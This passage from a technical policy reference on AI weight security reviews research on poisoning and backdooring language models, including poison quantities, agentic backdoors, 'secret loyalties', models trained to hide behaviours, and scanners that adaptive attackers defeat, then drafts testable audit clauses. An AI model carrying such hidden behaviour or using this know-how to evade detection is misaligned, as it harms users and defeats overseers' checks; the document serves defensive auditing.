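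Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a fault similar to Anthropic's compiler problem, in which the software ignored the model's scores for 1 percent of tokens and picked at random among the top candidates. The test easily detected the fault in Llama 3.1 8B. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed the mildest form when the tester had to allow for several kinds of hardware, but detected it once the researchers gave more weight to rare large gaps. A developer could run this test on its own live traffic, where it already has the seeds and can use matching hardware. Outsiders would need the weights, along with either the provider's seeds or answers generated with the randomness switched off.

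## Testing whether the approved weights are sound

A matching hash shows that a server holds the approved weights, but not that those weights are sound. According to Help Net Security, the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a copy of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the copy worked as a coding agent and encountered its trigger, it leaked the project's credentials. If a company approved such a copy and recorded its hash, every later hash check would pass. The alteration can also be very small. The BadEngram attack changed 0.02 percent of a model's parameters.

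Manufacturers use acceptance tests to check a product against stated limits before anyone uses it. For weights, Banerjee and Aarne distinguish between sabotage, which lowers a model's performance, and subversion, which plants behavior that serves the attacker. Subversion can be a general political bias, a backdoor, or a "secret loyalty", in which the model works toward the attacker's goals without a trigger. Poor performance and political bias affect ordinary answers, so testers can find them by asking enough questions. A backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears, and a model with a secret loyalty might hide it from testers.

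Models can have flaws that no attacker planted. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports on a research program announced in 2019 by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. The program found that models often learn false shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers may be able to exploit these like planted backdoors. An acceptance test should look for both shortcuts and backdoors, because the user suffers the same harm from either.

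### How much poisoned text is enough

The best-known evidence that outsiders can plant a backdoor through training data comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models of four sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter for 36 of the models, and either half or twice that amount for the other 36. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

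Banerjee and Aarne use this result to estimate how good a data filter would have to be. They assume a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 100 trillion tokens. They count 1,150 tokens per poisoned document, so 250 documents hold about 287,000 tokens. If a filter catches 99.9 percent of the poison, the attacker has to plant 287 million tokens, or 0.00029 percent of the training text, to get 287,000 past it. If the filter catches 99 percent, the attacker needs to plant only 29 million.

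The arithmetic is correct, but Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, which raises the total from 287 million to 420 million tokens. The attacker needs 250,000 documents in either case, so the correction changes little.

The filter is also unlikely to catch every kind of poison at the same rate. It may remove nearly all the gibberish but miss subtler poison completely, in which case the attacker needs only the original 250 documents. Banerjee and Aarne mention an attack on fine-tuning data in which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned samples even though it was told exactly how the attack worked. They also acknowledge assuming that the filter never discards good text. If it wrongly discarded 5 percent, the developer would lose 5 trillion tokens.

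The most doubtful assumption is that 250 documents would still be enough to plant a backdoor in a model 385 times larger than any in the experiment. Anthropic, which took part in the research, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behavior. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive fine-tuning the model into an assistant. They did find that further training on clean text slowly weakened another simple backdoor.

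Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behavior. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then fine-tuned them on clean data into agents that type commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. With 250 poisoned documents, it did not work at any size. With 2,500, the largest agent issued the command on only 1.4 percent of prompts, even counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. These were single runs, so the small figures are rough.

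The attack worked much better when poison made up 0.1 percent of 100 billion training tokens, or about 500,000 documents. The strongest version then succeeded on 13 percent of prompts for the smallest model, 52 percent for the middle one and 93 percent for the largest. All three were trained on the same amount of poison, so the larger models learned more from it. The table also applies the filter calculation to this result.

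| Poison that must get through | Planted if filter catches 99% | Planted if filter catches 99.9% | Share of 100 trillion tokens at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 287,000 tokens (Banerjee and Aarne) | 29 million | 287 million | 0.00029% |
| 420,000 tokens (Souly and colleagues' count) | 42 million | 420 million | 0.00042% |
| 100 million tokens (Hu and colleagues' agents) | 10 billion | 100 billion | 0.1% |

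An attacker would find it far harder to plant 100 billion tokens than 287 million. The last row may be too high for a frontier model, because larger models seem to learn more from the same poison. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that larger models kept less of the effect after fine-tuning, about 40 percent at 65 million parameters and under 15 percent at 1.3 billion. It measured a shift in which of two names a model favored, not a backdoor, and its models were tiny by current standards. The 287 million figure is therefore plausible for a crude backdoor and probably too low for a dangerous one, but nobody has published a test at frontier scale. Either way, a developer can't rely on its filter alone and has to test the finished model.

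### Capability and loss checks

The simplest acceptance test measures the model's loss, or average prediction error, on text it did not see in training. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) compares the perplexity of matched pairs of models, one trained on clean text and the other on partly corrupted text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so an increase in loss from 2.00 to 2.02 raises perplexity from 7.39 to 7.54, or about 2 percent. Perplexity on clean text rose with the corrupted share ε roughly as C × ε^a, where C and a are constants fitted to the results.

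They also prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, the exponent a should be 2, so that a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. But the exponents they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training stage. A standard therefore can't set one limit on loss for every model. A developer has to estimate the expected loss from its own earlier runs, since it can rarely afford to train a second, clean model for comparison.

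A loss check is suited to detecting sabotage and large-scale corruption, but it can miss small amounts of poisoned text. If corrupting 1 percent of the text raises perplexity by 2 percent, and the damage is proportional to the share corrupted, then poisoning 0.00029 percent of the text would raise perplexity by only about 0.0006 percent.

Capability tests have the same weakness. Hu and colleagues compared their poisoned models with clean ones on five standard benchmarks. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent and the clean one 58.3 percent. After fine-tuning, both were also about equally good at writing commands. Hu and colleagues concluded that such tests show no sign of the backdoor.

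Banerjee and Aarne want developers to run automatic tests at every checkpoint, including after the first stage of training and during fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues' results support testing again after fine-tuning. In their 1.7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor worked on 3 percent of prompts after the first stage and on 56 percent after clean fine-tuning taught the model to act as an agent.

A capability test also needs enough questions. A model that would answer 80 percent of a very large pool of questions correctly will usually score between 77.5 and 82.5 percent on a random sample of 1,000. That range is too wide for an assessor to enforce a one-point limit. With 25,000 questions, the usual range narrows to between 79.5 and 80.5 percent.

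### Behavioral tests

Behavioral tests check how the model responds to particular inputs, such as requests for dangerous information or political questions. If a model gives no harmful answer to a million randomly chosen customer prompts, testers can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than about three in a million such prompts. The result doesn't cover prompts that customers rarely send, and an attacker can choose one of those as the trigger.

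Testers can't find a backdoor's trigger by trying every possible phrase. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^25 five-token phrases, which would take about 300 billion years to test at a million per second. The search is somewhat easier than this because the trigger often doesn't have to be exact. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger phrase, and in some models a single token of it, can be enough to activate a backdoor.

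AI agents can search more cleverly. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or loyalty to a particular country, and not to admit it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

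The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs when it could only chat. Its best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. Its worst tool, which altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest, lowered the rate to 22.3 percent. Results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. When they had used written descriptions of it and the weaker training against confession, the agent succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs with the best tool. The tools helped much less with models trained on example conversations.

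These rates probably understate what stronger investigators can do, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025. But several of the behaviors, such as flattery, were easier to find than a backdoor would be, because they show up in ordinary conversation. Every model had something to find, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would wrongly flag a sound model. An acceptance test needs that figure too, because a developer would soon stop using a test that rejected good models.

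### Inspecting weights and internal activity

Banerjee and Aarne write that inspecting the inside of a model can often catch problems, such as backdoors, that behavioral tests miss. Researchers in the IARPA program developed two main ways to do this. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the researchers had other models for comparison, but it became much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion works backward from the model to the input that sets off the hidden behavior. It needs far more computing but was arguably the more successful approach. Reese and colleagues conclude that for large language models, the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers make traditional detection methods obsolete.

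Newer scanners have done better, within limits. Microsoft's scanner gets a model to repeat text it memorized in training, because backdoored models tend to leak the poisoned examples they were trained on. It then picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them, partly by whether they dominate the model's attention and make its output much less random. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it was effective, with few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when the backdoor produced varied insecure code, the scanner rebuilt a working trigger in most but not all of six models. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss some types of backdoor.

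The leak doesn't always occur. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was a user's obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 samples of the model's unprompted output, only one was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have triggered it. Searching backward from the bad action can also fail. Qin, Hua and colleagues knew what their models would do and looked for the circumstances that caused it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

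A method may also stop working once attackers know about it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) used a statistic computed from the weights to identify one of the trigger's tokens, without running the model or knowing that a backdoor existed. But against a simulated attacker who had adapted to it, the method found the trigger in none of 16 models. This is a serious problem for a published standard, because an attacker can privately test poisoned models with the required scanner until one passes.

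Other detectors monitor the model's internal activity as it runs. Researchers usually measure them by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen triggered input a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.987 to 0.992 on Llama 3.1 8B with a simple trigger that the researchers had planted.

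Such a score measures how well the detector recognizes a trigger when one appears, not the share of backdoored models it finds. Testers who don't know the trigger may never produce one. In live use, triggers are also very rare. Suppose the detector catches 99 percent of triggered requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of normal ones. If one request in a million contains a trigger, staff will receive about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

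*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares detection methods on one benchmark, which includes a backdoor designed to avoid detection. Some could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A developer might therefore learn that something is wrong with its weights without finding out what, and would have to decide whether that is enough to stop a release.

### Pass or fail, or evidence

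A claim can be judged pass or fail if the test is fixed in advance and the result shows whether the claim is true. The table sorts the main claims about a model by whether they can be judged this way.

| Claim | Status today |
|---|---|
| These are the weights that the developer approved | Pass or fail, by comparing hashes |
| Loss on a fixed set of unseen text is below a stated limit | Pass or fail |
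| The model scores at least a stated figure on a named test | Pass or fail, if the test is large enough |
| The model refuses a stated share of a fixed list of dangerous requests | Pass or fail for that list only |
| A named scanner ran on these weights, and staff investigated every alert | Pass or fail, as a claim about procedure |
| The training data contained no poison | Evidence only |
| The model has no backdoor | Evidence only |
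| The model has no secret loyalty | Evidence only |

A clean scan does not prove that a model has no backdoor, though a developer could easily present it as proof. If one model in 100 has a backdoor, and a scanner finds 60 percent of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 percent to about 0.4 percent. If the attacker built the backdoor to get past that scanner, a clean scan provides almost no evidence that the model is free of one.

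This evidence is useful only if readers know how often the method works. To measure this, a developer could have one team plant harmless backdoors in some copies of the model and another team search for them without knowing which copies are clean. If the searchers found all of ten planted backdoors, the developer could be 95 percent confident that they would find at least 74 percent of similar ones. Banerjee and Aarne propose a related check on data filters, in which staff plant samples that the filter should catch. They also want the US government to organize exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models. The results would still apply only to the kinds of backdoor that the testers thought of, so a report should describe the kinds tested, along with the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the hash of the weights.

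Developers have no dependable way to remove a backdoor once they find one. Reese and colleagues report that the methods tried in the IARPA program reduced the threat, but defenders could not be certain the model was clean afterwards. It is safer to reject the weights and return to a checkpoint from before the poisoning, if the developer can tell when that happened.

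## Writing requirements that can be tested

A rule about weights helps outsiders only if they can find out whether a developer has followed it. A requirement is testable if two independent assessors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. Suppose a law requires "appropriate security for weights". One assessor might pass a developer because it encrypts its backups, while another might fail it because 500 employees can copy the weights. Neither would be mistaken, because the law doesn't define "appropriate".

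### The parts of a testable requirement

To get that agreement, a drafter has to settle what the requirement covers, what state those things must be in, how the assessor checks, what result counts as a pass, what evidence the developer must hand over, who does the checking and how often. No single clause can replace everything in "appropriate security". This one covers only the theft of stored copies by one person:

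*The developer must encrypt every stored copy of a frontier model's weights so that nobody can decrypt it alone. Each quarter, an outside assessor picks 60 copies at random and watches an administrator try to decrypt each one without help. The developer passes if all 60 attempts fail.*

| Part | "Appropriate security for weights" | Rewritten clause |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Weights, with no mention of backups | Every stored copy, including checkpoints, backups and quantized versions |
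| Required state | "Appropriate" | Encrypted, so that nobody can decrypt it alone |
| Method | Not stated | The administrator with the widest access tries to decrypt copies alone |
| Threshold | Not stated | All 60 attempts fail |
| Evidence | Not stated | The inventory of copies, the random draw and a log of each attempt |
| Assessor | Anyone, including the developer | An outside firm whose fee doesn't depend on the result |
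| Frequency | Not stated | Every quarter, and after any change to the key system |

The condition on the assessor's fee is necessary but not enough. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that an auditor may still expect future work to depend on favorable findings. They would prefer a system in which the audited company doesn't pay the auditor directly, but they don't settle who should pay instead.

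The rewritten clause is also much narrower than the duty it replaces. A developer could satisfy it while leaving the weights readable on a badly protected server, which no court would call appropriate security. A law can keep the general duty to cover unforeseen cases and add testable clauses as a minimum for every developer.

### Examine, interview and test

NIST SP 800-53A, last revised in January 2022, explains how to assess each control in the SP 800-53 catalogue (NIST, 2022). *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts its procedures for companies that hold sensitive government information. The three assessment methods are to examine documents, settings or records, to interview the people responsible, and to test a safeguard by operating it under set conditions and comparing the actual result with the expected one.

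An assessor could use examination, interviews and testing to check a rule that two people must approve any copying of weights. The approval log shows whether two people are listed for each copy. Interviews with the approvers may reveal that they share a password or approve every request without reading it. In a test, one employee tries to copy a dummy model alone, and the assessor sees whether the system stops them. If the assessor only examined documents, a developer with a well-written policy and a broken approval system would pass.

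Ross and Pillitteri allow two findings, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied". An assessor can also use "other than satisfied" when they can't get enough information to decide. A rule about weights should follow this practice, because otherwise a developer could avoid failing by withholding its records.

NIST SP 800-53A doesn't set the number of methods an assessor must use, and NIST describes its procedures as a flexible starting point that organizations and assessors can tailor. Two assessors could therefore follow the guide, one by reading a policy and the other by running a test, and reach opposite verdicts. This flexibility suits a catalogue for many kinds of organization, but a clause about weights can be stricter and name the method, which should usually be a test. Interviews are still necessary where safety depends on someone's judgment, because a second approver who doesn't understand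 a request adds little protection. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that no existing audit scheme checks how well people understand the systems they are responsible for.

### The blanks in the NIST catalogue

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) leaves blanks for each organization to fill in. Some accept any value, and others offer a list of options. Assessors then judge the organization against the completed text.

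Control SI-7, the closest to a hash check on weights, requires an organization to use tools that detect unauthorized changes to software and information. The organization decides which software and information to cover and what to do when it finds a change. An optional addition, SI-7(1), requires integrity checks at startup, at particular events or at a regular interval, and the organization chooses which. The two hypothetical companies below both comply.

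| Blank | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| What to check | Every weight file on every server | The operating system on office laptops |
| When to check | At every startup and every 24 hours | Once a year |
| What to do about a change | Stop the server and call the security team | Add a line to a log |

Companies are supposed to choose these values based on their own risks, so a good assessor would criticize Company B, but its control would still meet the requirement as the company had filled it in. NIST warns that two controls with the same identifier may not offer the same protection, and that anyone who relies on another organization's control has to look at the values. A regulator that required only "compliance with SI-7" would learn very little from a developer's certificate.

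Ross and Pillitteri's guide includes a sample procedure for assessing a requirement that restricts administrator accounts to people or roles the organization names. The assessor first determines whether the organization has named them, and then whether only they have the accounts. On that wording, a company could name its entire engineering department and still pass.

In the draft SL5 overlay, Thiergart and colleagues fix some of these values in advance. They require a hardware-protected store for cryptographic keys, while the NIST control also accepts other safeguards that the organization chooses. The developer chooses any value they leave open, including how often it tries to smuggle data past its own defenses as a test. That interval should be easy to settle in a later draft, unlike the limit on outbound data, which depends on the size of the model.

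### Eight draft clauses

Some existing guidance for auditors comes close to a testable form. For secure development, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell the auditor to obtain a complete inventory of the models developed or modified during the period and check it against training logs and deployment systems. The auditor then examines the records for a sample of the models. The auditor also checks whether the developer signs its weights and checkpoints, keeps them under version control and validates them before deployment. Two auditors would probably agree on most of this, although the guidelines set no sample size or pass mark. Elsewhere the guidelines tell the auditor to confirm that "adequate coverage exists" against attacks on the model's inputs, which has the same problem as "appropriate".

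The eight clauses in the next table are illustrations written for this reference and do not come from any existing standard. A regulator would have to adjust the example numbers.

| Clause | Test | Evidence | Pass mark | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inventory.** The developer lists every copy of the weights, with its location and hash. | The assessor searches 20 storage systems, chosen that day, for weight files. | The list, the search results and records of storage purchases | No unlisted copy | That no copy exists outside the company or in disguised files |
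| **Hash check at load.** Servers refuse weights that don't match the approved manifest. | The assessor changes one bit in a test copy and tries to load it on 10 servers, then hashes the weights on 300 random servers. | The signed manifest, the server list and the hashes | All 10 servers refuse, and all 300 match | That the approved weights are sound, or that the other servers match |
| **Signed release record.** Each release has a signed record of its hash, parent, data, test results and approvers. | The assessor verifies every signature from the past year and compares the hashes with those in the test reports. | The records, the public key and the test reports | Every record is complete and every hash agrees | That the developer told the truth about the training data |
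| **Two-person approval.** Nobody can copy, replace or delete weights alone. | An authorized employee tries each action alone on a dummy model. | The results of the attempts and the approval log | Every attempt fails, and every logged action has two approvers | That the second person thought about the request, or that the two didn't collude |
| **Key custody.** Keys that decrypt or sign weights never leave dedicated hardware. | An administrator tries to export each key, and the assessor counts the devices. | The device register and the results of the attempts | Every export fails, and no device is missing | That an intruder couldn't use a key inside its device |
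| **Outbound limit.** All links out of the weight enclave together carry at most 1 megabit a second. | The assessor pushes random data through every link at once for an hour. | The network plan and readings from the assessor's own meter | No more than 450 megabytes gets out | That nobody could carry out a drive or use a hidden link |
| **Checkpoint retention.** The developer keeps a checkpoint from every 1,000 training steps offline for two years. | The assessor picks five checkpoints, and staff restore them. | The recorded hashes, and the loss logged during training | All five load, match their hashes and reproduce the logged loss | That the checkpoints are free of poison |
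| **Break-in attempt.** The developer withstands an attack by outside experts every year. | A team spends eight weeks trying to steal a dummy model that has the same protection as the real one. | The team's own log and the developer's alarm records | The team doesn't get the file | That a larger team, or one with more time, would also fail |

The inventory clause is the most important, because assessors use the inventory to choose what to check under several other clauses. If a developer leaves a copy off the inventory, that copy won't appear in any later sample. The Cloud Security Alliance's cross-check against training logs helps if the logs are complete. Brundage and colleagues also suggest adding up the developer's use of computing power to see whether it could have built an undisclosed model, and protecting and rewarding employees who report one.

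The break-in clause is the hardest to make repeatable. Two teams with the same budget may get different results, and a developer that chooses its own attackers could hire weak ones. The rule should therefore fix the team's time, budget and starting access, and a regulator should choose the team. Even then, passing the test would show only that, for example, eight specialists failed to break in within eight weeks. I would still keep the clause, because it is the only one that could expose a weakness the other seven don't cover.

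A requirement can set a minimum score on a scale instead of a simple pass or fail. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) scores each control from 0 to 3. For the origin of a model, 0 means untracked, 1 stated, 2 documented and 3 cryptographically signed. For encryption of the weights, 0 means none, 1 "ad hoc", 2 storage only and 3 full encryption with keys in dedicated hardware. This lets regulators track progress and raise the required score over time. But assessors may disagree about what counts as "ad hoc", whereas checking a signature gives a yes-or-no result. The scores also shouldn't be averaged, because a 3 for signing doesn't make up for a 0 for encryption.

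### How many servers to check

A large developer may have too many servers for an outsider to check them all, so the assessor checks a random sample of 300. If 1 percent of the servers run the wrong weights, each sampled server has a 99 percent chance of being correct, and the chance that all 300 are correct is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. A fleet with this fault would therefore fail the check about 95 percent of the time.

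| Share of servers with the wrong weights | Chance that a sample of 300 misses them all | Sample needed to find at least one 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | about 150 |
| 1% | 4.9% | about 300 |
| 0.5% | 22% | about 600 |
| 0.1% | 74% | about 3,000 |

As a rule of thumb, the assessor finds the sample size by dividing 3 by the share they want to detect. The earlier clause on encryption uses 60 copies because 3 divided by 5 percent is 60. The size of the fleet hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample, so 300 servers are enough for a fleet of 10,000 or a million. In a fleet of 1,000, a sample of 300 has a lower chance of missing the fault, about 3 percent.

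The pass mark matters as much as the sample size. If the rule tolerated one mismatch in 300 to allow for accidents, a fleet with 1 percent of its servers wrong would pass about 20 percent of the time. It is better to fail the developer on any mismatch and let it pass once it has checked every server and explained the fault. Repeated samples also help. If the same 1 percent stayed wrong for a year, four quarterly samples would all miss it only about six times in a million.

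Sampling is unlikely to find a single altered server. If one server in a fleet of 10,000 runs the wrong weights, a sample of 300 has a 3 percent chance of including it. An intruder who wanted to reach one customer might need to alter only one server. Finding it reliably requires a check on every server, such as the automatic hash check at load. The assessor's sample mainly shows whether the automatic check works.

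All these figures assume that the operator doesn't know which servers the assessor will pick. An operator who knew could load the approved weights on those 300 and run anything on the rest. The assessor would find no mismatch even if the other 9,700 servers were all wrong, and a larger sample announced in advance would have the same flaw. The order of events therefore has to be part of the requirement:

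1. The operator hands over a complete list of its servers and the model that each one runs, and can't change it afterwards.
2. The assessor draws the sample in the operator's presence, with dice or another source of chance that neither side controls.
3. All the chosen servers start hashing the weights in their memory at once, before anyone has time to replace them.

The time allowed for the third step has to be short, because a server with the approved files on a local disk that reads 8 gigabytes a second could load the 2-terabyte model in about four minutes. The assessor also needs a reason to trust the program that does the hashing, such as attestation by the chip. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI agents, cautions that attestation shows which code ran but not whether it behaved correctly. Someone therefore has to review the hashing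 program before the inspection.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues from more than 20 organizations proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference visible. The levels measure how confident the auditor is, not how safe the developer is, so an AAL-4 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's security is very poor. RAND's security levels measure the protection itself, so a developer could in principle have an AAL-1 audit of an SL3 system.

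| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor has to see | What can still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Answers from several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; written statements about training and staff | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the inside of key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use, release decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | Problems outside the sampled areas; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
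| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; training data; detailed logs; live monitoring; any system, document or employee the auditor asks for | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; chips altered before delivery |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure, attestation by the hardware, and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in cryptography |

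Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When they wrote, developers had already tried AAL-1 audits. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready in 2027 if large investments began soon.

AAL-1 is too weak for most of the eight clauses, because an auditor who can only send questions to a model can't search storage, hash the weights on a server or watch an administrator try to export a key. At AAL-2, auditors check that the model they studied is the one the company deploys, in part by building a statistical signature of its behavior. They can also examine release checklists and approval records. But they assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving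 them. The surprise draw of 300 servers needs neither assumption, so it gives stronger evidence on the one point it tests than the rest of an AAL-2 audit does. A developer could adopt it before AAL-3.

Brundage and colleagues would object to an audit limited to these clauses. They want auditors to look at the whole company, including its internal use of models and how it makes decisions, because an auditor who studies one component may draw the wrong conclusion about the rest. They are right about that risk. Passing all eight clauses would show that a developer looks after its weights, but not whether it should have built the model. But a narrow audit costs less and its findings are easier to repeat, so it is a reasonable place to start if the certificate states its scope.

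### Objections to checklists and audits

**Box-ticking.** A developer that has to pass eight tests may concentrate on them and neglect everything else. Brundage and colleagues list this among the most urgent risks for AI auditing, and fear that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". NIST has the same worry about government assessments. In the 2021 draft of its current procedures, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations*, it insisted that assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork", and it gives assessors room for judgment to avoid this.

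That answer has a drawback, because judgment is what makes two assessors disagree. It also matters what the checklist items require. A clause that a developer can satisfy with a document encourages paperwork, whereas a developer needs a working system to pass a test in which an altered file must fail to load. The objection is therefore strong against the "verify that a policy exists" items in much existing guidance, and weaker against direct tests. It still applies to whatever the tests leave out. The open-ended break-in attempt partly remedies this, because the attackers don't have to follow the list.

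Every added clause also produces false alarms, so adding more is not a remedy. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* notes that more auditing always looks better under a scoring system that counts only missed faults, and cites an analysis in which a redundant second check makes things worse. Suppose a developer proposes 100 releases, two of them bad, and the first check stops only one of the bad ones. Of the 99 releases that pass, one is bad, or 1.0 percent. If a second check misses the same bad release and wrongly blocks ten good ones, 88 good releases and one bad one remain, and the bad share rises to 1.1 percent. An assessor should therefore record how often each clause fails a sound system, and a regulator should drop clauses that only duplicate others.

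Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) report in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that developers release major models about every 110 days, so an annual audit could be three models out of date. They find that audit results about a model's behavior go out of date quickly, as users discover new ways around its safeguards. Results about access controls and logging last longer, and results about who makes decisions last longest. Most of the eight clauses concern access, logs and storage, so this problem affects them less than it affects tests of dangerous capabilities.

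The numbers in a clause can still go out of date. At 1 megabit a second, a thief needs 23 days to copy a 250-gigabyte version of a model, but only 2.3 days if developers fit the same abilities into 25 gigabytes. A drafter can avoid this by requiring that the smallest useful version take at least 20 days to copy. The permitted speed then falls automatically as models shrink, although someone has to decide which versions are "useful". Where a formula won't work, a law can state the duty and leave the numbers to an annex that a technical body updates.

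Certificates should expire when the conditions they depend on change. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name those conditions, such as the version of the model, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when they change. For weights, the condition can be a hash, so nobody has to argue about whether a change was large enough. But a developer that releases a new version every few weeks would need new certificates just as often. It would be sensible to recheck the release record automatically for each new hash and repeat the slower tests of storage and keys once or twice a year. Gomez and colleagues similarly recommend different intervals for different kinds of audit.

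**Audits that expose weights.** Every outsider with access to the weights is another person a spy could bribe or hack. If each account has a 1 percent chance of being taken over in a year, as an earlier example assumed, 20 employees who can copy the weights give an attacker an 18 percent chance of taking over at least one account. Five auditors with the same access would raise this to 22 percent. Gomez and colleagues accept that deeper technical access gives better assurance but raises security risk. They suggest giving each auditor only the access their task requires and having them work in a closed environment that no data can leave.

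The objection is weak against most of the eight clauses, because the assessor never needs to hold the weights. A hash reveals nothing usable about them, dummy models stand in for the real one, and the developer's own staff can type the commands while the assessor watches. The objection is much stronger for AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits and for any search for backdoors inside the weights, because the auditor needs the model itself. Protected areas on chips may eventually let auditors test weights without being able to copy them. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

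Strict security can also interfere with an honest audit. Under the draft SL5 standard, an assessor without the highest clearance could enter the protected areas only with a constant escort from the developer's own staff, who would log everything the assessor did. Brundage and colleagues, however, want auditors to work where the company can't observe their tests, so that it can't prepare for those tests next time. This conflict is serious when an audit uses a secret set of test questions, but it hardly matters for a hash check, because an operator who has watched every step still can't predict which 300 servers the next draw will pick.

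The audit report needs protection too, because details of unlisted copies, missing devices and servers that failed to refuse an altered file would help a thief. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and publishing a summary. For weights, the summary could safely include the clauses tested, the size of each sample, the number of failures and the date, but leave out where the failures occurred until the developer has fixed them.

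## What laws, codes and company commitments require

Existing law partly covers several of the eight draft clauses. The European Union has a code with detailed measures for storing weights, and three US states require large developers to publish how they protect theirs. The EU measures mainly address theft, while the state laws also cover tampering but let each developer decide what counts as protection. None of these rules requires a developer to show that its servers run the version it approved, and only the EU code mentions hashes, as an optional entry on a form.

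### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for those models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, spells out what this could mean. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the act, though signing is not conclusive evidence that they do. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

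In Commitment 6, signatories promise to protect their models against unauthorized release, unauthorized access and theft. Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include company insiders and a team of about ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million. That team is roughly equivalent to the attacker at RAND's SL3. The attacker in the draft SL5 standard has 100 times as many people and about 1,000 times as much money.

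Appendix 4 lists six measures for weights that the developer has not released:

1. The developer keeps a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores the weights. This is close to the inventory clause in the last section, but the registry needs no hashes, so it could list the right servers holding the wrong files.
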